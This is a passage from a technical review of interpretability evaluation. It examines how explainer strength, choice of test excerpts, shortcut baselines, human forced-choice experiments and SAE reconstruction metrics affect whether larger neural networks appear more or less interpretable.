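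These scores are also much higher than the average of 0.151 that Choi and colleagues quote from Bills and colleagues, although Llama 3.1 8B has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL. But the two studies used different text, prompts and simulators, and Choi and colleagues selected the best of many descriptions. Comparing scores from separate studies therefore can't show whether they rise or fall with model size.

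### Separating bad features from bad descriptions

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify the cause of each low score. The study covers 16,384 SAE features from Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each wrote one description of every feature. Llama 3.1 70B then scored the descriptions by detection and fuzzing, and an embedding model provided a third score.

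Their system breaks the descriptions into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. A phrase gets full weight if all three explainers produced a similar one, half weight if two did, and none if only one did. If each explainer writes a single phrase and two of them agree, the consensus score is one third. A person then compares the phrases with texts that activate the feature. If the texts share a pattern that the descriptions omit, the problem is the explainers. If the person can't see any pattern and the explainers disagree, the problem is the feature.

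Applying this method to networks of several sizes could show whether the share of bad features grows or only the share of bad descriptions. *DECODE* covers one network, so it can't yet answer that. The comparison could also be misleading because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, explainers may agree due to a shared bias. The person is in effect another explainer, who sees 20 texts or fewer and might miss a subtle pattern. If larger networks have more features with subtle patterns, this method would count many of them as bad, and the larger network would look less interpretable than it is.

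None of these studies used a stronger explainer to repeat the original experiment on the size of the subject model. Their explainers were also weaker than the best available now. For example, *DECODE* used two small commercial models and an open model from 2024.

### When a lower bound is enough

One reply is that a weak explainer can only make a network look less interpretable than it is. If the best available explainer's descriptions score 0.4, the best possible descriptions would score at least 0.4. On this view, scores from an imperfect explainer are still informative as lower bounds.

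The bound is less reliable than it appears, because some errors raise the score. For example, if a researcher generates 25 descriptions and reports the highest score, that score is partly luck. Choi and colleagues checked this on 100 neurons and found that scores on new text differed from scores on the text used to choose the description by only 0.04 on average. The difference could be larger with more attempts or less text.

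A high score can also reflect a poor description. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of the 0.6% of GPT-2 XL's neurons that GPT-4 had rated as well explained. The descriptions predicted when the neurons would be active with a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. The study also intervened on the neurons and found no evidence that they had the causal role the descriptions implied. *大语言模型的解释* quotes the original paper as finding that neurons with a correlation score of 0.9 had an average ablation score of only 0.6, or 0.3 when the test used only random text.

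So the score is a lower bound on how well a particular simulator can predict activations on particular text from a description, not on how well a person could understand the neuron.

Even a sound lower bound is not enough to rank two networks. Write $V$ for the score that the best possible descriptions would achieve, $s$ for the measured score, and $g$ for the shortfall, so that $V=s+g$. For a small network and a large one,

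$$V_{\text{large}}-V_{\text{small}}=(s_{\text{large}}-s_{\text{small}})+(g_{\text{large}}-g_{\text{small}}).$$

Suppose a small network scores 0.40 and a large one 0.30, and the explainer's scores are 0.05 below the best possible on the small network and 0.20 below on the large one. The best possible scores are then 0.45 and 0.50, so the large network is more interpretable. The measured scores rank the networks correctly only if the explainer's shortfall grows by less than 0.10 from the small network to the large one.

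Now suppose that, with the same explainer, the score rises from 0.30 on the small network to 0.40 on the large one. The explainer probably falls at least as far short on the large network, for the reasons Paulo and colleagues gave. If so, the true difference is at least 0.10. A rise under a fixed explainer is therefore much stronger evidence of a real difference between the networks than a fall is. Bills and colleagues found a fall, which a weak explainer could produce even if the networks were equally easy to explain.

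A fall in scores could still be convincing evidence that larger networks are harder to explain if the researcher could estimate how much the explainer's weakness lowers scores at each size. One way is to run a series of increasingly strong explainers on every network. If scores level off for both the small and the large network, and the large one levels off lower, the explainer's weakness becomes a less plausible cause of the fall. All the explainers might still share a limitation, or a much better one might find patterns that the others missed.

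Another way is to test the explainer on units whose correct description is already known. Atkinson and Feucht describe such a test of SASC, a method from researchers mostly at Microsoft. The researchers built artificial units that respond to a chosen phrase, such as "contains sarcasm", and SASC recovered the right description for 88% of them. When they added a lot of noise or restricted the text that SASC could search, the figure was about 67%. These tests measure the explainer separately from any real network. But the artificial units respond to concepts that people had already put into words, and the failures that matter are on units that respond to something nobody has named.

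## Does the score depend on which text the explanation is tested on?

To score a description, a researcher chooses one set of excerpts for the explainer to read and another for the scorer to test the description on. Either choice can change the score even when the network and the feature stay the same. If the choices differ between a small network and a large one, the difference in their scores may come from the text.

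The excerpts used to write an explanation should at least be separate from those used to test it, but sometimes they overlap. Chen found that EleutherAI's current scoring software draws both sets with the same random seed. For each of 50 features, the explainer had already read 10 of the 50 activating excerpts in the test.

### Four ways to choose excerpts

The simplest choice is to test the explanation on the excerpts where the feature is most active. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer shown only these excerpts often writes a short, specific description that fits them well but misses other text that activates the feature. The standard choice for simulation is a top-and-random set, which mixes the most active excerpts with random ones. Paulo and colleagues describe this method as biased, but say it takes little compute and gives a steady score from a few excerpts.

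A third choice is to sample by activation quantile. The researcher sorts the activating excerpts by strength, divides them into equal groups, such as tenths, and takes the same number from each. Weak activations then count as much as strong ones, which makes the test broader. But choosing the explainer's examples this way can cause problems. When Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer examples from every tenth, its descriptions were sometimes too broad to mean anything.

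The last choice is the full distribution, a random sample of all the text. This directly measures how often the description is right in ordinary use. But the same researchers estimate that an SAE feature is active in fewer than 0.01% of excerpts. At that rate, a random sample would need at least a million excerpts to include 100 in which the feature is active, and a language model would have to read them all.

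### How a description with low precision gets a perfect score

A cheaper sample can fail to reveal that an explanation is too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes a feature from the work of Bills and colleagues as active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", and reports that an explanation covering every "stop" still got a high score.

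Suppose "stop" appears 100 times in 100,000 tokens, and 10 of these follow "don't" or "can't" (the counts are invented). The feature is active only on those 10 tokens, but the description "the word 'stop'" predicts all 100. The description's recall is 10/10, or 1, and its precision is 10/100, or 0.1.

Over all 100,000 tokens, correlation would expose the problem. If the feature is equally strong wherever it is active, and recall is 1, the Pearson correlation is

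$$r=\sqrt{P\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-b}},$$

where $P$ is the precision, $q$ is the share of tokens that the description predicts, and $b$ is the share on which the feature is active. For a rare feature this is close to $\sqrt{P}$, and here it is 0.32.

Now suppose the description is scored on a top-and-random set of ten 64-token excerpts, five of each kind. If each top excerpt has one active token and the random ones have none, the set contains 5 active tokens and 635 inactive ones. The description loses points only if the 635 include at least one of the 90 misleading uses of "stop". Each inactive token has a chance of about 0.0009 of being one, so if the misleading uses are scattered at random, the chance that the set contains none is $(1-0.0009)^{635}$, or 56%. The description therefore gets a perfect score more than half the time, although its precision is only 0.1. If one misleading "stop" turns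 up, the correlation falls only to 0.91.

The rarer the feature, the more likely this is. In the table, recall is 1 and precision is 0.1 in every row.

| Active tokens per 100,000 | Wrong predictions per 100,000 | Correlation on all the text | Chance of a perfect score on ten excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 0.31 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 90 | 0.32 | 56% |
| 2 | 18 | 0.32 | 89% |

Adding more random text would eventually fix the simulation score, but not the detection score. Detection is scored by balanced accuracy, which depends on the share of inactive texts that the scorer wrongly accepts. For the feature in the middle row, only about 3% of inactive 32-token texts would contain a misleading "stop", so the detection score would settle at about 0.99 however many random texts the researcher added.

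Larger dictionaries contain more of these rare features. Paulo and colleagues ran two SAEs for Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens. In the SAE with 131,000 features, about 30% of the features were active at most 200 times, a rate no higher than the one in the last row of the table, and half of those were never active. In the SAE with 16,000 features, about 10% were active at most 200 times. Rarity also depends on the corpus. On text closer to the training data, the larger SAE's share of rare features fell from 30% to 15%.

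Researchers comparing a small network with a large one may well give the large one a bigger dictionary. More of the large network's features would then be rare, and the ten excerpts would miss more wrong predictions, which would raise its average score. A weak explainer probably lowers that average (see the previous section), but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

### Choosing test text to fit the description

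A researcher can search for a misleading "stop" rather than wait for one to appear in random text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* does this for GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. The researchers sampled 300 of about 1,700 such neurons. For each, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences. Precision was the share of these that activated the neuron. For recall, the researchers searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fitted the description.

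The average precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50 given in the previous section come from this test. For example, one neuron described as "days of the week" was active in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with random neurons.

Among the 300 neurons, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the original explanation score. Every neuron had an original score of at least 0.8, and a range that narrow weakens any correlation. Still, the result gives no reason to trust a description that scored 0.95 more than one that scored 0.85.

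Precision in this test differs from precision on ordinary text because GPT-3.5's list gives unusual phrases the same weight as common ones. The test also counts any activation above zero, so faint activity that the description was never meant to cover lowers recall. The method has an advantage for comparing networks, though, because its test cases come from the description, which makes wrong predictions as easy to find for rare features as for common ones. The study covers only GPT-2 XL, so it can't show whether precision changes with size, but it does show that two networks with equally high explanation scores could have descriptions of very different precision.

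Another way to measure precision is to use patterns of tokens as explanations instead of English descriptions. Gao and colleagues (2024) did this with an improved version of a method called Neuron to Graph. The method takes an excerpt that activates a feature and finds the shortest run of tokens that still produces at least half of the original activation. It then checks which of those tokens it can replace without losing the effect. A pattern for the "stop" feature might be "don't stop", which a computer can search for in a large amount of text with very little compute.

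On GPT-2 small, SAEs with more features, and with fewer of them active at once, were generally the easiest to describe this way. Rare features are therefore not necessarily harder to describe, even when a test penalises wrong predictions. The method suits features that respond to particular phrases, but it would do badly on one that responds to sarcasm. It also has a base-rate problem, because a feature that is active on most tokens is trivially easy to describe, since almost any pattern will have high precision.

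### The same feature on different text

The choice of corpus can change what a feature appears to mean. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) described this effect in an earlier Google language model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. As Chen summarises their result, an explanation depends on the data in which the researcher looks for the top activations. Suppose the strongest examples of the "stop" feature come from song lyrics that contain "don't stop" but never "can't stop". The explainer will leave out "can't", and a test on the same lyrics won't reveal the omission. If a researcher took one network's examples from lyrics and another's from news reports, the same feature could get a different description in each.

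In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices matter by scoring SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M (160 million parameters) and Apertus-8B (8 billion). They aimed for about 250 active features per experiment and changed one thing at a time.

They took text from four corpora: the Pile (a mixed collection on which the SAEs had been trained), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia, and code from GitHub. In a separate experiment, they made five random draws from the Pile, each time taking 10 of a feature's 100 strongest excerpts and producing a new description and score. They also compared two explainers, three paraphrases of each description and three SAE designs. The table gives the percentage of the variation in scores that they attributed to the corpus, the draw and the SAE design. The explainer and the wording account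 for the rest.

| Scoring method | Pythia: corpus | Pythia: draw | Pythia: SAE design | Apertus: corpus | Apertus: draw | Apertus: SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 | 50 | 2 | 39 | 47 | 3 |
| Detection | 60 | 20 | 1 | 46 | 17 | 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 0 | 29 | 8 | 0 |
| Purity | 24 | 63 | 0 | 23 | 62 | 1 |

The corpus and the draw together outweighed the SAE design in every row. The percentages depend on which alternatives the researchers compared. Computer code is very different from Wikipedia, so a study with four similar corpora would probably have found a smaller effect of corpus.

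Scores should depend somewhat on the corpus, because a feature for programming should behave differently on Wikipedia. That doesn't explain the disagreement between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the top ten on C4 less than ten randomly chosen features would have.

Scores can also differ between random draws of text, which is harder to justify. One Pythia feature got nearly the same description in all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score was 0.65 every time. Because the descriptions hardly changed, van der Ben and colleagues attribute the variation in the simulation score to the test excerpts.

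Errors like this should mostly cancel in an average over more than 200 features, and for detection they did. Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws. Its average simulation scores were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. Luck with individual features can't produce differences that large, so each draw must have changed something for many features at once, and it isn't clear what. The researchers' published simulation prompt asks for one activation per text, although they describe the score as token by token, so the instability may be worse here than in the original method.

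If a researcher scores a small network and a large one by this simulation method, with one draw for each, a difference of 0.2 could come from the draw alone. van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation over several draws and reporting how well the results agree, along with the corpus, the explainer and how the excerpts were chosen. Repeated draws would also give an error bar for the difference between two networks. Their study is about SAE designs, and network size could have a larger effect than design, but a single draw can't show that.

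The corpus also determines which features get a score. To find about 250 active features, the researchers had to sample 300 from Pythia's SAE and 2,000 from Apertus's. The average score therefore covers roughly 86% of the sampled features in Pythia, the smaller model, and 13% in Apertus. Network size doesn't fully explain this gap, because the Apertus SAE had four times as many features and the researchers used different thresholds for counting a feature as active. The features without scores are probably the ones that activate most rarely, and they make up most of the Apertus sample.

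### Rules that ignore the description

How a researcher cuts and marks an excerpt can reveal the answer. Chen used this in the middle-token rule described earlier, which outscored the language models on reconstructed fuzzing marks without using any description.

The same cropping affects simulation. Neuronpedia's excerpts for GPT-2 small are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of the activating ones the strongest activation is on the middle token. On 50 features, predicting activity only on the middle token gave an average correlation of 0.723. Jev read the descriptions and reached only 0.478 on 49 of the same features. Chen also trained a small model on such excerpts to predict which tokens would be active. It scored 0.526 with the descriptions and 0.438 when trained without any, so most of its score did not depend on the descriptions.

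Different test sets allow different shortcuts. Neuronpedia's newer runs for Gemma 2 2B, a larger network than GPT-2 small, use 127-token excerpts in which the strongest activation can be anywhere. The middle-token rule scores 0.552 on these excerpts, little better than guessing. But a rule that only counts the marks scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models, on a small sample of 12 features. The language models' scores of 0.838 on GPT-2 small and 0.794 on Gemma 2 2B come from different tests, so the lower score does not show that the larger network is harder to interpret.

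Chen works out the most that a rule could gain from the marks alone:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}\le\tfrac12(1+\text{TV}).$$

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the marks on activating texts differ from those on non-activating texts. It is 0 if every pattern of marks is equally common in both groups, and 1 if no pattern occurs in both. A researcher could make TV 0 by copying the marks for each non-activating text from a randomly chosen activating text of the same length. A rule that reads only the marks would then do no better than guessing. Chen derived this method but did not build a test set with it.

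Chen did build a test set without the position shortcut. It has 64-token excerpts of web text for 49 features of GPT-2 small, and the strongest activation falls at a random position. The average correlations were:

| What made the prediction | With the right description | With another feature's description |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| Best single position, the same for all features | 0.015 (no description) | |

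Chen recommends reporting every score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the description and the score with shuffled descriptions, all measured on the same excerpts. The score is evidence about the description only if it beats the rule's score and shuffling the descriptions lowers it to the rule's level or below. Both models in the table meet these conditions.

Accounting for these baselines could reverse a comparison between two networks. Suppose a small network scores 0.50 and a large one 0.45, but a rule that ignores the descriptions scores 0.40 on the small network's excerpts and 0.15 on the large one's. The descriptions then add only 0.10 to the small network's score but 0.30 to the large one's.

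The shortcuts may matter less for ranking the features within one network. Chen found that Jev's scores for the 49 features on the cropped excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on the new ones, and 0.51 with the scores of the middle-token rule. The study therefore did not show that cropping changes which features look most interpretable. It used one scorer and one SAE, and it could have missed a partial reordering. When Chen ran the same test on artificial rankings, it reliably detected the effect of cropping only once cropping contributed about 70% of the mixture.

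However, Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on the cropped excerpts to 0.331 on the new ones, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower. The new excerpts were also longer and included a larger share of random text, so the cropping may not explain the whole drop. A change in the average can leave the ranking of features within one network intact, but it can affect comparisons between networks, which usually rely on averages.

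The comparison could be unfair even if both networks were tested on cropped excerpts. The middle-token rule does best on features that are active on a single token, and it would do badly on a feature that stays active for a whole sentence. If the larger network had more of these sentence-long features, cropped excerpts would give the smaller network an advantage unrelated to its descriptions.

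## Can people predict what a unit does, and does network size matter?

Researchers can show a person examples of what activates a unit, without a written description, and ask them to predict its response to a new input. Human simulation accuracy is the share of these predictions that are correct.

The same approach works for a whole model if the person predicts its answer to a question instead of a unit's activity. Success at one doesn't imply success at the other. For example, someone could know exactly what a neuron responds to but not what the model will answer, because thousands of other neurons also affect the answer.

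### The forced-choice experiment

Zimmermann and colleagues asked people to predict which images activate units in nine image classifiers. In each trial, the participant sees nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it least. These 18 images serve as the explanation of the unit. The participant also sees two new images, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and picks the one that fits the strongly activating set.

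The natural reference images were photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The synthetic ones were feature visualisations, which a computer makes by starting from noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to increase the unit's activation.

The synthetic images were meant to remove an ambiguity in photographs. If a unit responds to feathers, the photographs that activate it most strongly will mainly show birds, and a viewer can't tell from them whether it responds to the feathers, the beaks or the sky. A participant can still get the trial right by choosing the bird, so a correct answer doesn't show that they know what the unit detects.

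Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each did at least five practice trials, then 40 real ones mixed with five very easy ones that checked whether they were paying attention. For the main comparison, the researchers drew 84 units at random from each network and collected 30 answers per unit. Over the whole study, more than 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of these passed every quality check.

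With natural images, accuracy was about 80% for all nine networks and did not rise with the number of parameters or training images. The newest networks, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored below GoogLeNet, which was the smallest and almost a decade old. The evidence that newer networks are no better is stronger than the evidence that they are worse, because most differences between networks were not statistically significant.

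Synthetic images helped people less than photographs did in every network tested. People's accuracy with synthetic images also tended to be lower for networks that classified images better. The researchers left out the vision transformers because there is no accepted way of making feature visualisations for them.

Dataset size may affect early and later layers differently, which averages over a whole network don't show. In the two networks trained on 400 million images, later layers were clearly easier to interpret than early ones. This pattern was much weaker in the same designs trained on about a million images. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that large datasets may make later layers more interpretable at the expense of early ones.

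The nine networks also differ in more than size. GoogLeNet and ConvNeXt have different designs, so a disadvantage of ConvNeXt's design could cancel out a benefit from its extra parameters. The comparison of datasets is better controlled because the designs match, but the networks trained on 400 million images also learned a different task, matching images to captions.

### How small a difference could the experiment detect?

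Zimmermann and colleagues used a pilot study to choose the number of units. In the pilot, two networks differed by 0.10 in accuracy, and the scores of individual units had a standard deviation of 0.15. They decided that a difference of at least 0.10 would matter in practice, and calculated that they needed about 86 units per network to reliably detect a difference that large.

Smaller differences are easy to miss. With 84 units per network and the pilot's standard deviation, the standard error of the difference between two networks is

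$$0.15\times\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{84}}\approx 0.023.$$

A true difference of 0.05 is only about twice the standard error, and the researchers' planned test at the 1% significance level would detect it about a third of the time. Halving the standard error would take four times as many units, or 336 per network. The study is therefore good evidence against a large effect of scale but not against a modest one. Even with more units, there would still be only nine networks in which to look for a trend with size.

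Choosing the units fairly is also difficult. The researchers picked a layer at random and then a unit within it, so that wide layers wouldn't dominate. But they sampled only the last layers of each block in GoogLeNet and only the feedforward layers in the vision transformers. If some kinds of layer are easier to interpret than others, part of the difference between two networks could come from this choice.

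### Easy images and a ceiling

The main experiment used the images with the most extreme activations, which makes the task as easy as possible. A test this easy can hide improvements in units that are already clear. In a standard model of two-choice tests, each image gives the participant a noisy impression of how well it fits, and $d$ is the average gap between the two impressions, in standard deviations of the noise. Accuracy is $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy rises from 0.76 to 0.92 as $d$ goes from 1 to 2, but only to 0.98 as $d$ goes from 2 to 3.

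An average of 80% leaves room for unclear units to improve, so a ceiling effect can't explain why they didn't. It could still hide gains in the clear units.

The researchers also ran harder versions, which kept the same reference images but used query images from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic images it fell close to chance. Units that people found easy in the first version did not necessarily stay easy. This suggests that people had learned what a unit's most extreme images look like, but much less about how it behaves in general.

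One objection is that the harder images may activate the unit for a reason the reference images don't show. To check this, the researchers plotted the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units and found a single smooth peak for each, with no separate cluster of strong activations. But a single peak doesn't rule out the objection. The neuron from the first section that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars could also have a single peak if both activate it about equally strongly.

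The harder versions included only two networks, ResNet-50 and its counterpart trained on 400 million images. These networks have nearly the same number of parameters, so this experiment doesn't show whether a larger network would do better when the images are less extreme.

### Do participants know what they are looking at?

Zimmermann and colleagues allowed each person to take part only once, so nobody could improve by practicing on one network before judging another. They did not test whether participants were familiar with what the images showed. For example, a unit that responds to one breed of dog will look uninterpretable to someone who can't tell it from similar breeds, but a dog breeder might find it obvious. If larger networks learn finer distinctions, their scores could fall because participants don't know those distinctions, much as a weak explainer can lower a written explanation's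 score.

The images may also differ from those the network was trained on. All the photographs came from ImageNet, even for the networks trained on 400 million other images. A unit in one of these networks might respond to something rare in ImageNet, such as a particular kind of diagram. The ImageNet photographs that activate it most would then be poor matches with little in common.

### The Machine Interpretability Score

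Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a rule that compares images. DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgements of how similar two images are, compares each of the two query images with all the reference images. For a query $q$, let $\Delta(q)$ be its average similarity to the strongly activating references minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The predicted probability of a correct answer is

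$$p=\sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)]\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $q^+$ is the strongly activating query and $q^-$ the weakly activating one. The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the average of $p$ over 20 trials for the same unit. The constant $\alpha$ is the only part fitted to human data, using 5% of the units from the 2023 experiment.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.60 to the strong references and 0.30 to the weak ones, while $q^-$ has 0.35 and 0.45. Then $\Delta(q^+)$ is 0.30, $\Delta(q^-)$ is −0.10 and the difference is 0.40. If $\alpha$ were 5, $p$ would be $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88. If both queries were equally similar to both sets, $p$ would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

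The researchers checked the score (MIS) against people in three ways. Across 14 experimental conditions covering the nine networks, average MIS and human accuracy had a Pearson correlation of 0.98. Agreement on averages is a weak test, though, because two older similarity measures did just as well (0.98 and 0.99), and one of them had a correlation of only about 0.5 with human accuracy on individual units.

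The second check, on individual units, is more convincing. DreamSim's correlation was 0.80, and the estimated maximum that noise in the human answers allows is 0.82. For the third check, the researchers ran a new experiment on GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. They picked the 42 untested units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest, then had 236 people do the forced-choice task on them. People did best on the high-scoring units, worse on randomly chosen ones and worst on the low-scoring ones, as predicted.

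If the rule, a fixed comparison of image similarity, can predict people's accuracy this well, people may not need to work out what a unit detects to do the task.

### What the score found in 835 networks

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then scored more than 70 million units from 835 vision networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. Networks that classified ImageNet images more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5, so accuracy accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation between networks. The human experiment with photographs had found no such relationship, but it included only nine networks.

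Larger networks are often more accurate, but so are networks with better designs or training methods. A correlation with accuracy therefore can't, by itself, separate the effect of size from the effects of design and training.

The best units scored about 0.95 in most networks, so the differences between networks' averages came mainly from the lowest-scoring units. Some networks had a distinct group of units that scored only slightly above 0.5. If a tenth of a network's units scored 0.5 instead of 0.9, its average would fall by 0.04, more than a third of the gap between the highest- and lowest-ranked networks. A large network could therefore have a lower average than a small one and still contain many more clear units.

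Within networks, convolutional and linear layers scored higher than normalisation layers, which supports the concern about drawing units from different kinds of layer. GoogLeNet still scored highest when the researchers scored almost every layer of every network. Wider layers tended to score higher, as expected if more units reduce superposition. But the researchers measured width relative to the rest of the network, and it may correlate with depth, so this doesn't show that widening a network would make it more interpretable.

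Training time also affected the score. The researchers scored a ResNet-50 after each of 100 passes through ImageNet. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined while its accuracy kept improving. The number of parameters was constant, so size can't explain the decline. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as those for colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones. Even before training, the score was above the chance level of 0.5, and many units seemed to respond to colour, so 0.5 is too low a baseline for judging whether a network has learned anything interpretable.

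A complex unit might get a low score even if people can understand it. For example, a unit that detects things to sit on could respond most strongly to images of a stool, a saddle and a park bench. A person might recognize what these different-looking objects have in common even if a similarity rule does not detect it. The new human experiment supports the score for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, but these are older networks, and the score could be less accurate for the newest ones.

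The human test and the MIS also assume that each unit is worth interpreting on its own. Replacing the units of one ResNet-50 layer with the features of an SAE ten times as large raised the average MIS from 0.854 to as much as 0.922. The gain was small for a GoogLeNet layer that already scored 0.912.

### Predicting a model's answers

Tests on language models more often measure whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defines a version called counterfactual simulatability. A model answers a question and explains its answer, and a person uses the explanation to predict the model's answer to a different question.

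Suppose a model's answer is that a shop is closed on Sunday, and its explanation is that "the sign lists Monday to Saturday". A person could infer the model's answer for every day of the week from this explanation. If the explanation were "it's closed on Sundays", they could not infer the answer for Tuesday, and the question about Tuesday would count as unsimulatable. The first explanation has more generality because it covers more new questions. Precision is whether the inferences are right. If the model then answers that the shop is closed on Tuesday, the first explanation was misleading.

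A correct prediction doesn't prove that the explanation helped, since the person might have guessed the answer anyway. Two later studies, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), therefore use two phases. The predictor first answers without the explanation and then with it. The second study uses both people and language models as predictors, and it follows earlier experiments that include one by Hase and Bansal from 2020. Barez and colleagues call the gain explanation utility:

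$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{with explanation})-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no explanation}).$$

If the same person does both phases, some of the gain could come from practice or from having more time to think. A control group that sees an irrelevant explanation in the second phase would measure this.

Explanation utility can be misleading when the models differ in size. Suppose the predictor knows the right answers and, without an explanation, assumes that the model does too. The numbers below are invented.

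| Subject model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Explanation utility | Share of mistakes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 38% |
| Large | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 40% |

The large model is easier to predict in both phases because it is usually right. Its explanations look much less useful when measured by the difference in accuracy, but about equally useful when measured by the share of mistakes they remove. A researcher could correctly report any of these three results as the effect of size.

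The choice of new questions also matters, because if a new question is almost the same as the original, people can often predict the model's answer by repeating its first one. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* compares several ways of generating new questions, including controlled edits to the original. A fair comparison of model sizes would give every model the same questions, chosen so that the models' answers are hard to guess without an explanation.

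The explanations are harder to hold constant, because the subject model often writes them. A larger model might score better only because it writes more clearly. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares self-generated explanations with verbalised feature attributions, which put into words how much each part of the input affected the answer. Applying the same attribution method and wording to every model would at least remove the advantage of clearer writing.

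## How well does a sparse replacement reproduce the network, and how large must it be?

The tests described so far need a person or a model to predict what a unit or a network will do. Researchers can also test a sparse replacement by running the SAE in place of part of the subject model and measuring how much worse the model then predicts text. A bad result means that the SAE's features leave out something the model uses, but the test doesn't measure whether anyone understands those features.

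A sparse replacement usually reproduces the network better when its dictionary is larger or when more features can be active at once. To compare a large network with a small one, researchers therefore need to know how many features each replacement needs to reproduce its network equally well.

### Scoring the copy

Normalised reconstruction error compares the SAE's mistakes with those of a trivial substitute that outputs the average activations on every token:

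$$\text{error}=\frac{\sum_t\|h_t-\hat h_t\|^2}{\sum_t\|h_t-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $\hat h_t$ is the SAE's copy of it, and $\bar h$ is the average of $h_t$ over all tokens. An error of 0 means the copy is perfect, and an error of 1 means it is no better than using the average for every token. Many papers instead report explained variance, which is 1 minus this error.

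*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the squared error by the squared size of the activations, without subtracting the average. Suppose a layer has one neuron, with activations of 9 and 11 on two tokens, and the SAE always outputs 10. The formula above gives an error of 1, as it should for an SAE that has learned only the average. Dividing by $9^2+11^2$ gives an error of about 0.01.

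Reconstruction error also weights all parts of the activations equally, though later layers may rely on some parts and ignore others. In most layers of GPT-2 small, activations on the first token of a text are more than ten times as large as those on other tokens. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., OpenAI, 2024) found that SAEs reconstructed these first-token activations with unusually low error. But in the layers where the activations were so large, replacing them with the reconstructions harmed the model's predictions more at the first token than at other tokens.

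Downstream loss, the model's prediction loss with the SAE in place, measures that damage. If the loss rises from 2.0 to 2.2, the replacement costs 0.2. To turn this into a percentage, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, use a common formula for the fraction of loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{H^*-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the SAE in place, and $H_0$ is its loss with the activations set to zero. The score is 1 if the SAE leaves the loss unchanged and 0 if it raises the loss as much as zeroing the activations does.

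Replacing activations with zeros sets a very low standard. Researchers usually train these SAEs on the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, so setting it to zero erases everything the model has computed about the text so far. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, the normal loss is 2.0, and setting the residual stream to zero raises it to 12.0. A simple model that predicts each token only from the one before it has a loss of 4.0.

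| Replacement | Loss | Recovered, with zeros as the baseline | Recovered, with word pairs as the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.2 | 98% | 90% |
| Mediocre | 2.5 | 95% | 75% |
| No better than word pairs | 4.0 | 80% | 0% |

With zeros as the baseline, a replacement that reduces a language model to counting word pairs still recovers 80% of the loss. The baseline loss can also differ between networks. If setting activations to zero raises the loss by 10 in one network and by 5 in another, a replacement that raises the loss by 0.2 recovers 98% in the first and 96% in the second.

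### The SAE for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, five sixths of the way through the network, for 40 billion tokens. Replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions recovered 98.2% of the loss, relative to a baseline of replacing them with zeros. They argued that a more natural measure is the amount of compute needed to train a language model with the same loss. By that measure, GPT-4 with the SAE in place was equivalent to a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

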